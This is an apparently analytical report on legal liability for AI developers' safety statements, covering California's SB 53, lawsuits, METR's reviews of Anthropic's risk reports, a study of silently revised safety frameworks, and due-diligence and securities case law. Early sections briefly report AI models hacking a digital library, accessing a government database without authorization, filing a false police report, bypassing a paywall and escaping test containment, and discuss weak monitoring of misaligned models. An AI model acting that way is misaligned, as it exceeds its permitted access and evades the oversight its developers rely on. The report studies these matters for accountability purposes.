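In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. They filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in the same San Francisco court that California used, and under the same consumer law, but they want only an injunction.

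These plaintiffs quote the developers' most alarming statements and write that the developers "are not wrong", whereas most people who challenge a safety statement say that the developer made its models sound too safe. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a warning in Anthropic's amended registration statement for investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

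The plaintiffs are therefore mostly challenging an implied statement, that the companies can keep developing such systems and control the risk. They say that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their models. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to Philadelphia's police and the bypassing of a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. The last two involved Anthropic's models, according to news reports cited in the complaint. The plaintiffs also cite reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. That is far more than the 80 that OpenAI is said to have admitted, although the larger count covers several companies and may use a looser definition.

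A general warning about the future does not prove that a particular system card is false, because a developer can believe both that AI might one day be catastrophic and that today's model is below its thresholds. But such warnings make it hard for the developer to argue that a risk was unforeseeable, so a court might expect more care before the company issues a reassurance. However, if plaintiffs quote every frank warning back at the company that gave it, lawyers will advise executives to give fewer.

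The groups also face a practical obstacle, because as private plaintiffs they will each need to show a loss of money or property.

### Can a conclusion be right but poorly supported?

METR, the nonprofit that Johnson mentions, has tested Anthropic's conclusions more directly. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR published a review of that claim on October 20 and reached a mixed verdict.

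METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A law against false statements does not easily cover this situation. If the risk really was low, the rating was true, however thin the evidence behind it. A regulator would have to argue that readers took the rating to mean something more, for example that Anthropic's safeguards were keeping the risk low. The reason for the low risk matters because effective safeguards might also protect the public from the next model, while a model's limited ability gives no protection once a more capable one arrives.

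METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Withholding them may have been lawful, since SB 53 allows some redactions, but a lawful redaction can still leave the remaining text misleading. A developer that removes its worst examples should make sure that the remaining text is still fair without them.

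In November METR criticized a different part of the August report, saying it understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal data for a separate assessment, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

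Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic and METR therefore now agree that the threshold matters, but they may still disagree about how to interpret the data from existing models. METR's criticisms are expert opinions, not legal findings, but they could become evidence in a later case, because a developer that repeats a conclusion after a well-informed reviewer has questioned it will find it harder to argue that it acted reasonably.

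### Promises that developers broke or rewrote

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, made an early accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, which the Midas Project interpreted as triggering a duty to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself.

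OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only if a model combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, but it accepted that the wording was ambiguous. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. The Midas Project could publicize its complaint, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

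If a developer reasonably misreads an ambiguous promise in its framework, SB 53 might excuse a false statement such as "we followed our framework", but it would not excuse the failure to follow the framework.

It is also difficult to hold a developer to a promise that keeps changing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers change their frameworks without clearly telling readers. He collected every public version that he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its changes. He then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

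Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

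| What the developer's account disclosed | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not what had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu counts the last two groups as "silent" under a strict standard, a rate of 64%, and only the last group under a lenient standard, a rate of 30%. The other four pairs all belonged to xAI, which published no account of its changes.

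Developers also loosened commitments more often than they tightened them. Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Google DeepMind defined a research threshold partly by progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and its list of twelve changes did not mention this. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for most of its revisions, but not for the largest, in which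 58 of 86 material changes were unannounced by the strict standard.

Removing a number from a framework can make a developer's later statements much harder to prove wrong. In the hypothetical case, the framework set the biological-weapons threshold at 50%. If the developer had earlier replaced that figure with "a high proportion of correct answers", the true score of 58% would no longer clearly cross the threshold, and the developer could argue that its false score of 31% had made no difference.

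The 30% figure is more dependable than the 64%. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed and uncertain cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, they often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but agreed far more often about whether the developer had mentioned it at all. If each section of a framework counts once, however many commitments changed within it, the 64% falls to 49% and the 30% to 20%. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other regulated industries, so his results don't show whether AI developers are unusually secretive.

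He cautions that leaving a change unmentioned does not prove an intention to hide it. The people who write a list of changes may describe only the ones they care about. An unlisted change may also be lawful. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification need not list each change. Still, an announcement that thresholds are sharper could mislead readers if the new version omitted the most precise part of one.

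Developers can also leave out an event rather than a change in policy. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack because the reporting rule covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. By the time of KQED's July article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. A developer that knew of an escape and still advertised its secure testing would be leaving out something readers needed to know, even if no rule required it to report the escape.

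### Errors that developers corrected themselves

OpenAI corrected errors in Astra's HealthBench scores, and Anthropic corrected errors in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. These errors were fairly simple compared with the disputes above.

A prompt correction counts in a developer's favour because it limits how long anyone relies on the mistake and suggests good faith, but it does not show that the original statement was reasonable. If a simple check revealed the HealthBench error, a regulator can ask why nobody ran that check before publication. The omission would be harder to excuse if the wrong figure concerned biological weapons rather than medical knowledge. But if regulators treated every correction as an admission of carelessness, developers would have a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

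A correction also helps readers only if they can see it. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label. Two of the changes were material, so two people could have downloaded what appeared to be the same document and received different promises.

### The disputes by kind

Factual errors are the easiest to prove but among the hardest for outsiders to find, because companies keep the test logs internal. This is probably why developers themselves reported the clearest examples. Outsiders have had more success challenging promises, which they can compare with a developer's visible conduct, and omissions that an incident or a reviewer with special access reveals.

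Some disputes fit more than one kind, so the table lists each under the kind that fits best. For example, if OpenAI said it was monitoring its tests when it was not, it both misstated a fact and broke a promise.

| Dispute | Statement in question | Kind of error alleged or admitted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench correction | Astra's scores on medical tests | Wrong fact | Corrected by OpenAI |
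| Claude Mythos Preview corrections | A quotation and an outside group's findings | Wrong fact | Corrected by Anthropic |
| METR's October review | The risk from misaligned models is low | Unsupported conclusion, with some omission | Published review |
| METR's November criticism | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Unsupported conclusion | Published review |
| Public Citizen and others against five developers | Developers can control the risks they describe | Unsupported conclusion | Lawsuit filed |
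| Zhu's study | Developers' accounts of changes to their frameworks | Omission | Academic study |
| California against OpenAI | Models are monitored and tested securely | Unkept promise, with some omission | Lawsuit filed |
| Midas Project against OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex complied with the framework | Unkept promise | Public complaint |

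## What have courts accepted as reasonable precautions against a false claim?

No court has yet decided what makes an AI safety statement reasonable, but courts have long judged whether sellers of pencils, toys and phone services took enough care to stay within the law. Some had supplied faulty goods, and others had made claims they could not support. Sellers who escaped liability usually had a system for preventing mistakes and evidence that staff used it. Many who lost had trusted a supplier's assurance or tested very little.

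### How a due diligence defence works

The leading Canadian case began in 1970, when the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a contractor to dispose of its garbage. The contractor covered several freshwater springs with fill and piled garbage on top. The mound came within twenty feet of a creek and polluted it. A court convicted the contractor, and prosecutors also charged the city.

In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada held that prosecutors did not need to prove that a city accused of pollution had intended it or known about it, because wrongful intent would be almost impossible to prove in most regulatory cases. But the Court did not want to punish defendants who had done nothing wrong, so it made due diligence a defence to most regulatory offences. Prosecutors must prove the forbidden act beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant can then avoid conviction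 by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care.

A defendant can do this by showing that it reasonably but mistakenly believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent, or that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The developer in the hypothetical case would argue mistaken belief, because it thought its model had scored 31%, which would have made its system card accurate. It would still have to show that a careful company would have trusted the figure.

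The Court put this burden on defendants because they are usually the only ones who know what precautions they took, particularly when the defendant is a "large and complex corporation". The same reasoning fits an AI developer, although Canadian decisions do not bind American courts.

When an employee commits the offence, the employer has to show that it set up a proper system to prevent such offences and took reasonable steps to make the system work. The Court did not apply this test to the city, which had not presented evidence of its care, and ordered a new trial. The case therefore gives no example of a defendant passing the test.

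British consumer laws use a similar formula, requiring the defendant to prove that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence. City of Nottingham Trading Standards' *Ensuring compliance with Trading Standards law* (2011), a guide for businesses, explains that precautions are the system for complying with the law, while diligence means making sure that people follow it. A company that writes a good compliance manual but doesn't make sure its staff follow it has taken precautions but has not been diligent. Because the defence requires "all" reasonable precautions, a defendant that skipped one can lose however many others it took.

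In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a due diligence defence to false advertising. Prosecutors had charged a travel company over advertisements for holidays at "wholesale prices". The statute excused an advertiser that had made an error despite taking reasonable precautions, but only if it had corrected the advertisement promptly. The Court left the burden of proof on the advertiser. It struck down the correction requirement because a person could take every care before publication and still go to prison for reacting too slowly afterwards. The ruling supports judging a safety statement by what the developer did before publishing it, and treating any later correction as a separate matter.

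### How much checking is enough?

Three British cases show what amounts of checking are inadequate. The figures come from Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases*, a summary for local businesses.

| Case | Product | What the company did | Why its defence failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett v Boots (1980) | Pencils with too much heavy metal | Told suppliers about the safety rules and made compliance a condition of purchase | It took no samples |
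| Rotherham v Raysun (1988) | Crayons wrongly described as "poisonless" | Had one packet analysed from a yearly batch of 7,000 to 10,000 dozen | One packet was too few, and nothing showed that the manufacturer had tested any |
| P and M Supplies v Devon (1991) | Toys with detachable eyes | Inspected 114 toys and tested 18 from a batch of 80,000; a director visited the factory | It did not prove that the sample was statistically adequate |

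Boots lost even though the court accepted that random sampling might not have found the bad pencils. A company that omits a reasonable check therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the check might have failed. The hypothetical developer might argue exactly this, saying that a quick look at the scoring software could easily have missed the fault. The court also said that what was reasonable for Boots might not be reasonable for a small village shop. By the same logic, a court could expect more checking from a developer with thousands of staff than from a start-up.

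Raysun had asked its agents in Hong Kong to tell it only about bad test results, and they reported none. They would also have reported none if the manufacturer had never tested the crayons, so their silence proved very little. An AI developer would have the same problem if its reviewers reported only the faults they found, because an empty list could mean that the evaluation was sound or that nobody had looked at it.

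In P and M Supplies, the company had to justify the size of its sample. If one toy in ten had been defective, a random test of 18 would have found no defects about 15% of the time. The Nottingham guide lists factors to consider when choosing a sample size, including the seriousness of a failure, the size of the batch, earlier results and the cost of testing. It gives no minimum percentage, and a court would be unlikely to accept the same percentage for crayons as for car brakes.

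Some precautions take so little effort that it is hard to excuse leaving them out. One jeweller sold a "waterproof" watch that filled with water after an hour in a bowl. The jeweller argued that it had relied on the wholesaler's reputation and experience, but lost because it could have tested a watch in a glass of water. In *Riley v Webb* (1987), a wholesaler had dealt with its supplier for 15 years, and its order forms included a general term that goods must meet any relevant legal requirements. The court thought the wholesaler should have asked for a specific assurance about the goods or named the regulations in the contract.

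Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a defendant that relied on someone else's information must show that it was reasonable to do so, considering what it did or could have done to verify the information and whether it had any reason to disbelieve it. *Kenworthy v The Council for the Borough of North Tyneside* (2007) concerned a painted toy hammer bench that contained too much lead and chromium. The sales agent had relied entirely on a German supplier's guarantee. Nobody had tested the batch of 900, and the agent had not asked for the supplier's technical files, which he could have had for free. Magistrates rejected his due diligence defence. The High Court quashed the conviction on a different ground, that the magistrates had not considered whether the toy endangered children, so the case is only weak authority on what the agent should have checked.

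Companies have also won. The crisp manufacturer Golden Wonder sold some underweight bags, but it had used the best type of filling machine available and made random checks to ensure that no machine consistently underfilled. It could not economically weigh all 20 million bags it produced each week, and the court accepted its system as sufficient. In another case, the court excused a coal merchant whose driver had deliberately disobeyed written instructions. The company had given the instructions to its drivers, displayed them in the weighbridge office and run checks at the weighbridge. Neither system was perfect, but each dealt with a known risk and was in use when the offence happened.

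These decisions are better read as illustrations than as rules. In *Naish v Gore* (1971), Lord Widgery left it to the magistrates who had heard the evidence to decide whether a trader's precautions were reasonable, provided they understood the law, so another court could reach a different result on similar facts without contradicting him.

### When is a true claim still unlawful?

In the product cases, something was wrong with the goods. Canadian competition law goes further and penalizes companies for making performance claims without testing them first, even if the claims are true.

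The telecommunications company Rogers advertised that customers of its Chatr brand would have "fewer dropped calls" than customers of new rival networks. Canada's Commissioner of Competition took Rogers to court, alleging that the claim was false and untested. In August 2013 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice decided that the claim was not false or misleading, and later testing supported it. But Rogers had still broken the law because it had not properly tested the claim in several cities, including Calgary, Edmonton and Montreal, before making it.

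Norton Rose Fulbright's *Losing A Battle But Winning The War* (2013) sets out the court's guidance on what counts as an "adequate and proper" test. The test must come before the claim, and its adequacy depends on what the claim conveys to the public. It must be verifiable and show that the result was not due to chance, but it does not have to be scientifically exacting. It should also follow an established practice that the industry accepts. Independent validation helps but is not essential. A company's technological advantages can help confirm that a test was adequate but cannot replace the test.

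Rogers then argued that it had been duly diligent. According to *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014), York University's commentary on the decision about penalties, Rogers had inferred from the design of its network that it would drop fewer calls, and had seen publicity about its rivals' problems. It also said that the industry did not test in every market. The court rejected the defence because Rogers could have tested its network but chose to advertise without doing so. The court imposed a penalty of $500,000, far below the $5 million to $7 million the Commissioner wanted, partly because the claim had proved to be true.

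An AI developer might similarly reason that a new model must be safe because it closely resembles an older model that passed its tests. Under the approach in Chatr, that inference could support a test of the new model but not replace it. METR thought the conclusion in Anthropic's risk report was probably correct but the evidence for it was weak. Canadian law on performance claims would treat that weak evidence as a violation even if the conclusion were correct, but SB 53 does not.

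### What evidence must an American advertiser hold?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement known as substantiation. The rule goes back to the FTC's 1972 decision on Pfizer's advertisements, which said that a sunburn treatment would anaesthetize nerves in sensitive skin. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note from the period, explains that making a claim without a "reasonable basis" became unlawful even if the claim was true. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but it has used the test ever since.

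The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An FTC notice on homeopathic drugs lists the factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. An advertiser that claims a particular level of support must have at least that much. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation applies the same rule to implied claims of support. A developer that writes "extensive expert testing found no dangerous capability" would therefore need extensive expert testing, even if a smaller study would have justified a more modest claim.

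In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that POM Wonderful had advertised its pomegranate juice deceptively. The company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on studies, and its advertisements suggested that the juice could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. POM had promoted favourable results from small studies without mentioning less favourable results from larger ones. Its spending on research did not protect it, because its claims went further than the research as a whole supported.

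The court also limited what the FTC could demand. The agency had ordered POM to have at least two randomized controlled trials, which assign people at random to a product or a comparison, before making further claims about disease. The court allowed the FTC to require one trial but found that it had not justified a general requirement for two. The court worried that too high a standard would keep useful and truthful health information from the public, contrary to the constitutional protection of commercial speech. AI developers could make the same objection if a regulator demanded more evidence than a safety statement needed.

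The FTC applied the substantiation rule to AI accuracy in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy, but the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing, and customers were submitting marketing text. On non-academic text, the tool was right about 53% of the time.

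Officials have given different accounts of where the 53% came from. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, attributes it to internal testing. An FTC statement quoted in the National Law Review refers instead to "independent testing". If Workado had already measured 53% and advertised 98%, its fault would be much worse than a failure to test. The company settled, so no court resolved the question.

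The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes a claim about its detectors, and to keep that evidence. Under the proposed order, the evidence had to be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado had to post a description of it within a day of making a claim. An order against one company does not bind others, but it shows what the FTC considers adequate. A developer could follow it by saving the test logs, model version and settings before publishing a system card.

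The current FTC is trying to encourage AI development, but it still pursues false claims. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, that treated the service as a tool for deceiving consumers. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a "dual approach" in which the agency does less to police what AI products can do but continues to police what companies say about them. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), from the same firm, reports more than a dozen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025, many involving claims made to other businesses. The same substantiation standard applies to those claims, so a developer with sophisticated customers cannot expect a lower one.

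California has a narrower rule. Its False Advertising Law lets the Attorney General and certain other officials, but not private plaintiffs, demand the evidence behind some advertising claims. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove a claim false or misleading and cannot win just because the advertiser lacks support for it.

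### Is a precaution worth its cost?

Golden Wonder did not have to weigh every bag, and the FTC considers the cost of producing evidence. Judge Learned Hand expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The court held that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours. The harbour was crowded and busy in wartime, so an accident was fairly likely, and an attendant would have cost little by comparison.

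Suppose the hypothetical developer could have checked its scoring software for $5,000, and the check would certainly have found any serious fault. A false score causes a disaster only if the developer releases the model with weak safeguards and someone then uses it to do great harm, so P combines the chance of a fault with the chance that the fault leads to disaster. The table uses invented probabilities and a loss of $1 billion.

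| Situation | Chance of a serious scoring fault | Chance that the fault leads to disaster | Expected loss | Is a $5,000 check due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, lower estimate of disaster | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | No |
| No warning, higher estimate of disaster | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Engineer has logged an anomaly, lower estimate of disaster | 30 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

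The first two rows show a serious weakness in the formula. Its answer depends on whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart. A developer could choose the lower number and claim that it had no duty to check. The calculation also leaves out smaller harms, such as misleading a regulator, and including them would strengthen the case for checking.

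The third row is more useful. In this example, the engineer's warning makes a fault thirty times as likely, so the check becomes worthwhile even on the lower estimate of disaster. A company that could reasonably have skipped a check may need to make it once someone notices a possible fault.

### Can a developer rely on what its competitors do?

Rogers argued that its industry did not test in every market, but the argument failed. American courts have long treated similar arguments with caution. In 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Most tug operators did not supply receivers at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. Receivers were cheap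 and reliable, and Hand reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Custom is still evidence of what is reasonable. A British car dealer won a case over a false mileage reading by showing that it had adopted a recognized code of practice, drawn up in consultation with the Office of Fair Trading. It had also trained its salesmen to use the code and reinforced it at regular meetings. But the maker of a toy tricycle lost despite a test report showing that the tricycle met the relevant published standard. The maker had not asked whether it also met the legal safety requirements, and a protruding part could have injured a child.

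An AI developer could use a competitor's practices to show that a precaution was unusual or expensive. That evidence would help less if the precaution was cheap and the whole industry had neglected it. Even if no developer checked its scoring software by hand, a court could decide that all of them should have. Once several developers publish a method for finding scoring errors, a company that ignores it will find it harder to argue that the precaution was unknown or impractical.

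### When do written procedures count?

Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Later laws on tax evasion (2017) and fraud (2023) create similar offences but require "reasonable" prevention procedures. In 2019, a House of Lords committee recommended that official guidance rule out a stricter reading of "adequate", under which procedures could seem inadequate simply because they failed to stop a bribe.

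The fraud offence, in force since September 2025, applies to large organizations. It could apply directly to an AI developer with a sufficient link to the UK if an employee dishonestly made a false safety statement to win business for the company. An honest scoring error would not be enough, because it would not be fraud.

Government guidance on these laws sets out six principles:

- **Risk assessment:** the company works out how and where the offence could happen.
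- **Proportionate procedures:** its precautions match those risks and the size of the business.
- **Top-level commitment:** senior managers support prevention and take responsibility for it.
- **Due diligence:** the company looks into the people who act on its behalf.
- **Communication:** staff know the rules and receive training.
- **Monitoring and review:** the company checks that its procedures work and improves them.

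Following the guidance does not guarantee a defence. The Home Office's fraud guidance says that even if a company follows it closely, the defence could still fail if the company has not addressed a risk specific to its own business. It also says that having no risk assessment will rarely be reasonable. An AI developer's assessment might identify scoring faults, weak elicitation and last-minute edits as ways a false statement could reach the public.

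Juries have rarely considered the adequate procedures defence. In *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018), a refurbishment company had won contracts worth about £6 million after its managing director arranged bribes for a project manager at the client's property adviser. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped a further one, introduced an anti-bribery policy and reported the matter to the authorities. The jury convicted the company despite its arguments that a business of about 30 people did not need elaborate rules and that it already had payment controls, contract terms forbidding bribery and policies requiring honesty.

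Skansen had ceased trading and had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which missing precaution was decisive, and a Crown Court verdict does not bind other courts. Still, the verdict suggests that general policies about honesty may not be enough, and that a company cannot rely on procedures it introduced after the offence. A developer with a policy that "all published information must be accurate" would have a similar problem if it had no specific procedure for checking test scores.

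### How would the hypothetical developer fare?

Courts in different countries have repeatedly considered the timing of a company's checks, whether the checks were proportionate to the risk, whether staff carried them out, and how the company responded to warnings. A California court applying SB 53 could reasonably do the same.

The developer would need evidence from before it published the 31% score, so records with reliable dates would be important.

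Having checked very little would count against the developer, because precautions should be proportionate to the possible harm. A false reassurance about biological weapons could contribute to many deaths, so a safety claim about them needs more checking than a claim about how well a model writes poetry. The model had also appeared well below the threshold, which might have made the staff less suspicious. But a fault in the scoring software can produce a low score as easily as a borderline one, so the apparent margin would be a poor reason to skip the check.

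A written rule that a second engineer must review all scoring software would help the developer only if one had reviewed this software, or if the developer could explain why a normally reliable system had failed once. The coal merchant won because it was carrying out its checks and one driver defied them. A developer whose staff routinely skipped the review to meet release dates could not make the same argument.

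The worst fact for the developer is that its engineer logged an anomaly eight days before publication, which was probably enough time for a colleague to rescore some answers by hand. The company might say that the people who approved the system card never saw the log. *Tesco v Nattrass* complicates the separate question of whether the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, but the developer could lose on due diligence either way, because a reasonable system would have passed the warning to someone who could delay publication. The developer's defence would be much stronger if it had such a system and the engineer ignored clear instructions to use it.

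A careful developer could still publish a false score and be excused. Its position would resemble Golden Wonder's if it had used well-tested software, rescored a sensible sample of answers by hand and investigated every anomaly, but still missed a rare fault.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A laboratory can measure the lead in a crayon directly, whereas a model's score depends on elicitation, tools and settings, and is only a stand-in for the danger people care about. Even "accuracy" can be hard to define. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues in its comments to the FTC on a proposed policy about AI accuracy that a language model can closely match the statistical patterns of its training text without matching the facts of the world. The sampling cases therefore help more with scoring errors, where someone can establish the right answer, than with judgements such as "this model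 could not replace an expert".

The Ontario court in Chatr could also look for an established test that the industry accepted, but AI developers often have no such test. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. A court would have to rely more on experts, who may disagree about whether a developer's method was good enough.

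Hindsight is a particular danger when standards are unsettled. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, criticizes recent Canadian decisions for using hindsight to judge companies that had to design systems for events nobody had yet experienced. Once investigators have found a scoring fault, the check that would have caught it looks obvious. A fair court would ask which checks a careful developer would have chosen before anyone knew where the fault was.

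The laws are also worded differently. British defendants must prove that they took "all" reasonable precautions, while California's SB 53 requires only that the statement was reasonable. A developer that missed one sensible check might lose under the British test and still qualify for SB 53's exception.

Finally, Rogers could have avoided liability by waiting to advertise its dropped-call rate until it had tested it. A large AI developer that releases a new frontier model can't wait, because SB 53 requires it to publish a risk summary even if the available tests are poor. A court should allow for that when judging whether the summary was reasonable.

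## What must the people who sign a document check for themselves?

Most defendants in the product cases were companies, but US securities law also holds individuals responsible for a document they signed, even if other people wrote it. A signatory can usually rely on a named expert for the expert's part of the document, unless there is reason to doubt it. The signatory has to investigate the facts behind everything else, and trusting capable colleagues is rarely enough.

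Congress wrote these rules for companies that sell shares and bonds, so they do not cover an ordinary system card. But in November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public using a document that discussed the risks of its models, and the rules apply to every safety statement in that document.

### Section 11 of the Securities Act

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business, finances and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if, when the statement took effect, it contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Investors don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and most don't have to show that they read the document.

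The company has no due diligence defence, so it is liable even for an innocent mistake, although it can reduce the damages by proving that the share price fell for some other reason. Its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, but each can avoid liability by proving that they took enough care.

How much signers must check depends on whether a named expert vouches for that part of the document. If one does, as when an auditor has certified the accounts, signers must show that they did not believe the part was untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so. For any other part, they must have made a "reasonable investigation" that gave them good grounds to believe it. The standard is the care a prudent person takes in managing their own property.

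SB 53 requires a statement to be reasonable but does not mention an investigation. A developer could argue that California's lawmakers would have copied the 1933 wording if they had wanted to require one. SB 53 also penalizes the developer, not the executive who approved the system card. For system cards, the section 11 cases are therefore useful mainly as a detailed record of what judges expect a careful approver to do.

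### BarChris: who relied on whom

BarChris built bowling alleys and was always short of cash, because it paid for construction long before its customers paid for the alleys. In May 1961 it raised money by selling debentures, a type of bond. Within eighteen months it sought protection from its creditors, and more than sixty investors eventually joined a suit under section 11.

The registration statement in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (McLean, 1968) put the company's backlog of orders at $6.9 million, when the true figure was about $2.4 million. It said the money raised would pay for expansion and working capital, but over 60% went straight to overdue debts. It also did not mention that many customers had fallen behind on their payments. The judge considered the defendants one at a time.

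| Defendant | Position | Relied on | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo | Executive vice president | No one | He knew the true facts |
| Vitolo and Pugliese | Founders; president and vice president | Colleagues who understood finance | A director is liable whether or not he reads or understands what he signs |
| Kircher | Treasurer and accountant | The lawyers and the auditor | He knew the facts and had withheld some of them from the lawyers |
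| Trilling | Controller | The people who prepared the document | He knew the company's books and must have known of some errors |
| Birnbaum | Secretary and in-house lawyer | The people who prepared the document | He made no investigation, and as a lawyer should have known that he had to |
| Auslander and Rose | New outside directors | Assurances from management | They did not check the contents, and being new was no excuse |
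| Grant | Director and outside lawyer who drafted the document | Answers from the company's officers | He did not compare the answers with contracts and minutes |
| Coleman and the eight underwriters | A banker on the board, and the banks selling the debentures | Management's answers to the banks' lawyers | Nobody verified the answers |
| Peat, Marwick | Auditor | Management's answers about events after the audit | Its accountant did not follow up warning signs |

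Several of the outsiders did succeed on one point, their reliance on the auditor for the 1960 accounts. Those accounts were an expert's work, and the outsiders had no reason to doubt them. They could not rely on the lawyers' drafting in the same way, because a document does not become entirely an expert's work when a lawyer writes it.

Auslander, a bank chairman, inquired about BarChris before joining its board and received good reports. He then signed a signature page with no document attached, understanding only vaguely that it was for the SEC. He had checked the company's reputation but nothing it was telling investors. An AI executive who approves a system card because the evaluation team is excellent makes the same mistake.

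Grant is a harder case, because he was honest and had worked on the document for weeks. Judge McLean accepted that a director does not have to carry out an audit, but thought it fair to expect "a check of matters easily verifiable". Grant could have tested the backlog figure by asking to see the contracts, but he asked the officers and believed them.

The auditor failed in its review of events since the audited accounts. It gave this job to an accountant who had never led an engagement. He spent about twenty hours on it, asked sensible questions and did nothing to verify the answers. The papers he read contained enough warning signs that he should have done more work, though the judge did not expect a second audit.

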